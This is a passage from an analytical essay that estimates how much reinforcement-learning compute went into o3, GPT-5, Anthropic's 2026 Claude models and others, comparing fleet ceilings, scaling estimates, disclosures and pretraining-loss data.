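The two figures are compatible. The ceiling can rule out claims that are far too high, and it would fail only if OpenAI had many more chips or much more time than outsiders believe. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate of about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If these were all H100s, the ceiling would rise by about a third, which makes little difference here. But the ceiling doesn't show whether the run used half the fleet or a thousandth of it. The guess from R1 does point to an amount, but it depends on the assumption that OpenAI needed about as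 much RL for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1.

Averaging the two would be a mistake. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 60 million hours, or $120 million, but no evidence supports that amount. The midpoint would be 40% higher if OpenAI had owned twice as many chips and used the extra ones only for ChatGPT, even though o3 would be the same.

A better method is to start from the guess, widen it to allow for the method's past errors, and then check whether it breaks any bound. Widening gives 0.3 to 38 million hours. The top of that range is a thirtieth of the fleet ceiling and would cost less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei said companies were still working towards. Neither bound narrows the range, so it depends entirely on the comparison with R1.

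The size of OpenAI's fleet is more useful for checking whether the estimate is plausible. To use 1.5 to 7 million H100-hours in four months, OpenAI would have needed 500 to 2,400 H100s, or 2,000 to 9,600 if the run took one month. DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1 and had far fewer to spare than OpenAI. OpenAI's numbers would be small for a flagship model, which is a reason to favour the upper half of the range, although it may have had too few good tasks to use more chips, or may have wanted to improve its methods first.

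Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a higher guess, based partly on rumour. It puts o3's RL run at about the same chip time, in H100-equivalents, as GPT-4's pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 19 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation and cost about $39 million. Redwood also thought that AI companies had room to scale RL to about 30 times o3's level. That would take 580 million H100-hours, or roughly half of OpenAI's fleet for four months.

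The best single estimate for o3 might be 10 million H100-hours ($20 million), but an actual figure of 1 million or 40 million would not be very surprising.

At utilisation between 2% and 10%, the wider range converts to 2 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If o3 started from the same pretraining, its RL stage added between less than 0.1% and about 36% to that compute. On these figures RL was the smaller part of o3's training, but the range is too wide to give its share to within a factor of ten.

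### GPT-5: between 10% and 200% of pretraining

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's RL compute was 10–200% of its pretraining compute. Its median estimate for GPT-5's total training compute was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thought the total was probably below 10^26 FLOP.

A rough reconstruction needs only a figure for pretraining and the ratio. If GPT-5 used GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reports, the pretraining figure can come from Epoch AI's range of 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. The calculation is then:

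1. The low end of pretraining plus 10% for RL is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. The high end plus 200% is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
3. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's median.

The total exceeds 10^26 only if pretraining and the ratio are both fairly high, which fits the judgement that it was probably lower.

The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is the weaker input. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On an unchanged base model, a tenfold increase in post-training compute would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, and a second would take it to 100%. The range for GPT-5 therefore runs from one tenfold increase to slightly more than two. OpenAI has confirmed one tenfold increase, from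 o1 to o3.

If total training compute is the median estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, RL used 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at a 10% ratio of RL to pretraining compute, and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at a 200% ratio. At 10% utilisation, that range is 13 to 93 million H100-hours, which would cost $25 million to $185 million. At 3% utilisation, it would cost $84 million to $620 million.

OpenAI had enough chips for any of these cases. Its fleet in mid-2025 was perhaps 820,000 H100-equivalents, the geometric mean of its totals at the end of 2024 and 2025. Over the four months between o3 and GPT-5, it could have supplied 2.4 billion H100-hours. The largest case would have used only 13% of them.

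Scaling from DeepSeek-V3.2's minimum budget gives 0.3 to 1.3 million hours, at most about a tenth of the low end of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's range is more believable for a company that was trying to scale up RL, but it is mostly a judgement about growth and isn't based on any measurement of GPT-5.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to put its effort into RL on a smaller model. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers: a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could match an older model with $200 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more training tasks, and each experiment would have cost more. Competitors were also already ahead in coding.

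The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 also depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. An older list from Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly above Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. The later estimate of about 63,000 H100s for 122 days works out to 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is much further above that median.

### Did RL catch up with the largest training runs?

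Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that RL compute would grow tenfold every three to five months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs, probably by 2026, and then only about fourfold a year. The forecast started from the old estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, but the corrected figure is roughly 10^22.

The table shows when RL would catch up from each starting point, counting from January 2025 and assuming that the largest runs used 10^26 FLOP then.

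| Time for a tenfold increase in RL | Starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Starting from 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| 4 months | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| 5 months | April 2026 | April 2027 |

The correction delays the date by 6 to 12 months. The date also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth from 10^22 FLOP at the four-month pace would not reach that level until the end of 2026.

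A pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP takes 93 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, about 900 times the 101,000 H800-hours that R1-Zero's RL training took. At the four-month pace, RL would close this gap in chip time by April 2026, five months before it would match pretraining in FLOP.

The forecast that the tenfold jumps would have to stop was almost certainly right. There would be room for five more between o3's release and December 2026. Even if o3 used only 10^23 FLOP, five jumps would bring the total to 10^28, more than OpenAI's whole fleet could have supplied in four months. RL runs for the open models hardly grew during 2025.

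The timing is harder to judge. If xAI's "pretraining scale" meant equal compute, its reinforcement learning compute had caught up with its pretraining compute by July 2025, earlier than any date in the table. Nobody has published figures that would show whether the same happened at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

The second part of the forecast has been less accurate, at least for Anthropic. A frontier of 10^26 FLOP growing fourfold a year from May 2025 would have reached about 9 × 10^26 by December 2026, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute spending did keep growing at roughly the expected rate. Josh You of Epoch AI found that it was rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's extra spending must therefore have gone to something other than larger final runs for these models.

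### What Anthropic disclosed about its 2026 models

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models each took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and some models took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, adds that a follow-up message confirmed that the figure includes post-training and RL.

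This limit is far tighter than outsiders could calculate from chips. Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for RL alone in four months at 10% utilisation, which is twelve times the limit.

McCandlish said "most," so there may be exceptions, most likely the largest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were under 10^26 FLOP, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. McCandlish also has no access to other companies' training figures and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so the cap can't be applied to OpenAI or Google.

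McCandlish gave the figure while explaining why compute thresholds such as California's 10^26 miss capable models, and Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. A low figure supports that argument and makes the company look efficient. But the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

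Nesov's reply shows how much one disclosure can change an outside estimate. Nesov had guessed from Anthropic's prices and assumed profit margins that Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic. After the announcement, Nesov considered a pretraining figure four times lower and cut the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. To keep the prices consistent with a smaller model, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic uses its chips less efficiently when serving customers.

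Nesov's revised figures allow a rough limit on RL compute for these models:

1. A quarter of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 7.5 × 10^25 for pretraining.
2. If the total was at most 10^26, at most 2.5 × 10^25 was left for RL and everything else.
3. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that pays for about 7 trillion tokens on a model with 450 billion active parameters.
4. If rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens, there could have been up to 140 million of them.

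That is less than twice the number in Reflection's RL run for Beam, so a leading company could plausibly have run that many. But the result depends on a guess about pretraining compute. If pretraining took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, RL could have taken the same amount.

RL could have been expensive even within the cap on FLOP. An RL stage of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $140 million at 10% utilisation and $460 million at 3%, so Amodei's forecast of RL spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars could have come true for a model well below 10^26 FLOP.

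OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its GPT-6 models. If its fleet grew threefold in 2026, in line with its spending, the whole fleet would supply about 15 billion H100-hours in four months, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP at 10% utilisation. That upper bound is too loose for outsiders to infer much about how OpenAI trained the models.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives RL compute unless it states a wider scope. Conversions between FLOP and H100-hours use 10% utilisation.

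| Model | Method | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Whole fleet for four months | Up to 1.1 billion H100-hours | OpenAI had about 384,000 H100-equivalents |
| o3 | Amodei's remark | Below about 100 million H100-hours ($200 million) | Amodei knew roughly what OpenAI was spending |
| o3 | Scaling from R1 | 1.5–7 million H100-hours | o1 needed as much RL as R1, apart from model size |
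| o3 | Scaling from R1, with wider errors | 0.3–38 million H100-hours | o1 was within a factor of ten of R1, apart from size |
| o3 | Redwood Research's guess | About 19 million H100-hours | RL took as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining |
| GPT-5 | Whole fleet for four months | Up to 2.4 billion H100-hours | OpenAI had about 820,000 H100-equivalents |
| GPT-5 | Scaling from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3–1.3 million H100-hours | Similar scores mean similar compute |
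| GPT-5 | Share of pretraining | 13–93 million H100-hours (0.5–3.3 × 10^25 FLOP) | RL was 10–200% of pretraining |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure | Below 10^26 FLOP for all training | The figure includes RL |
| Claude Opus 4.5–4.8 | Anthropic's cap minus pretraining | Up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP (70 million H100-hours) | Pretraining took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-6 models | Whole fleet for four months | Up to 15 billion H100-hours | OpenAI's fleet tripled in 2026 |
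| Composer 2.5 | Cursor's 85% share | 2.8–5.1 times the base model's compute | Continued pretraining took 10–50% of the added compute |
| Beam | Published chips and duration | Up to 18 million H100-hours | All the chips ran for four weeks |

For OpenAI and Anthropic, none of the rows gives a lower bound, so outsiders can't rule out a very small RL stage for o3.

### Does RL now rival pretraining?

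The direct evidence that RL can use as much compute as pretraining, or more, comes from developers. xAI described its RL for Grok 4 as being at pretraining scale, and Cursor says it used far more compute on Composer 2.5 than went into the base model. In his 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert says frontier post-training is becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

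Anthropic has also published indirect evidence. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any RL. Kaplan compares it with AECI, Anthropic's internal index of performance on many benchmarks. A lower loss is better, and so is a higher AECI. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

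| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The nearly equal losses support SemiAnalysis's report that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model. They also suggest that most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

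These figures show that RL was effective, but they don't show that it was expensive. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training improved a model as much as $180 million of pretraining, and such a cheap RL stage would produce the same pattern in the data.

Pretraining also improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. So higher scores are weaker evidence of more RL in 2026 than when OpenAI was reusing one base model. Some gains may still come mainly from RL. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, for example, the AECI score rose by 4.7 points while the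 loss fell by only 0.002.

Part of the dispute is about whether to measure RL's share in chip time or in FLOP. If RL and pretraining take equal chip time, with 30% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL, RL accounts for half the cost but a quarter of the FLOP. At 3% utilisation for RL, its share of the FLOP falls to 9%. In the Claude Opus example above, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of RL and 7.5 × 10^25 of pretraining would take equal chip time at 10% and 30% utilisation respectively.

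RL probably uses about as much chip time as pretraining at some developers, and probably more for Cursor's models. The public evidence doesn't establish this for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the evidence that RL rivals pretraining in FLOP is weaker still. A claim that RL is "half of training" is best read as referring to chip time or money unless the developer says otherwise.

The comparison could also become harder. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits tied partly to pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that developers under such a limit might use smaller base models with more intensive RL, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Part of the rise in RL compute would then be relabelled pretraining.
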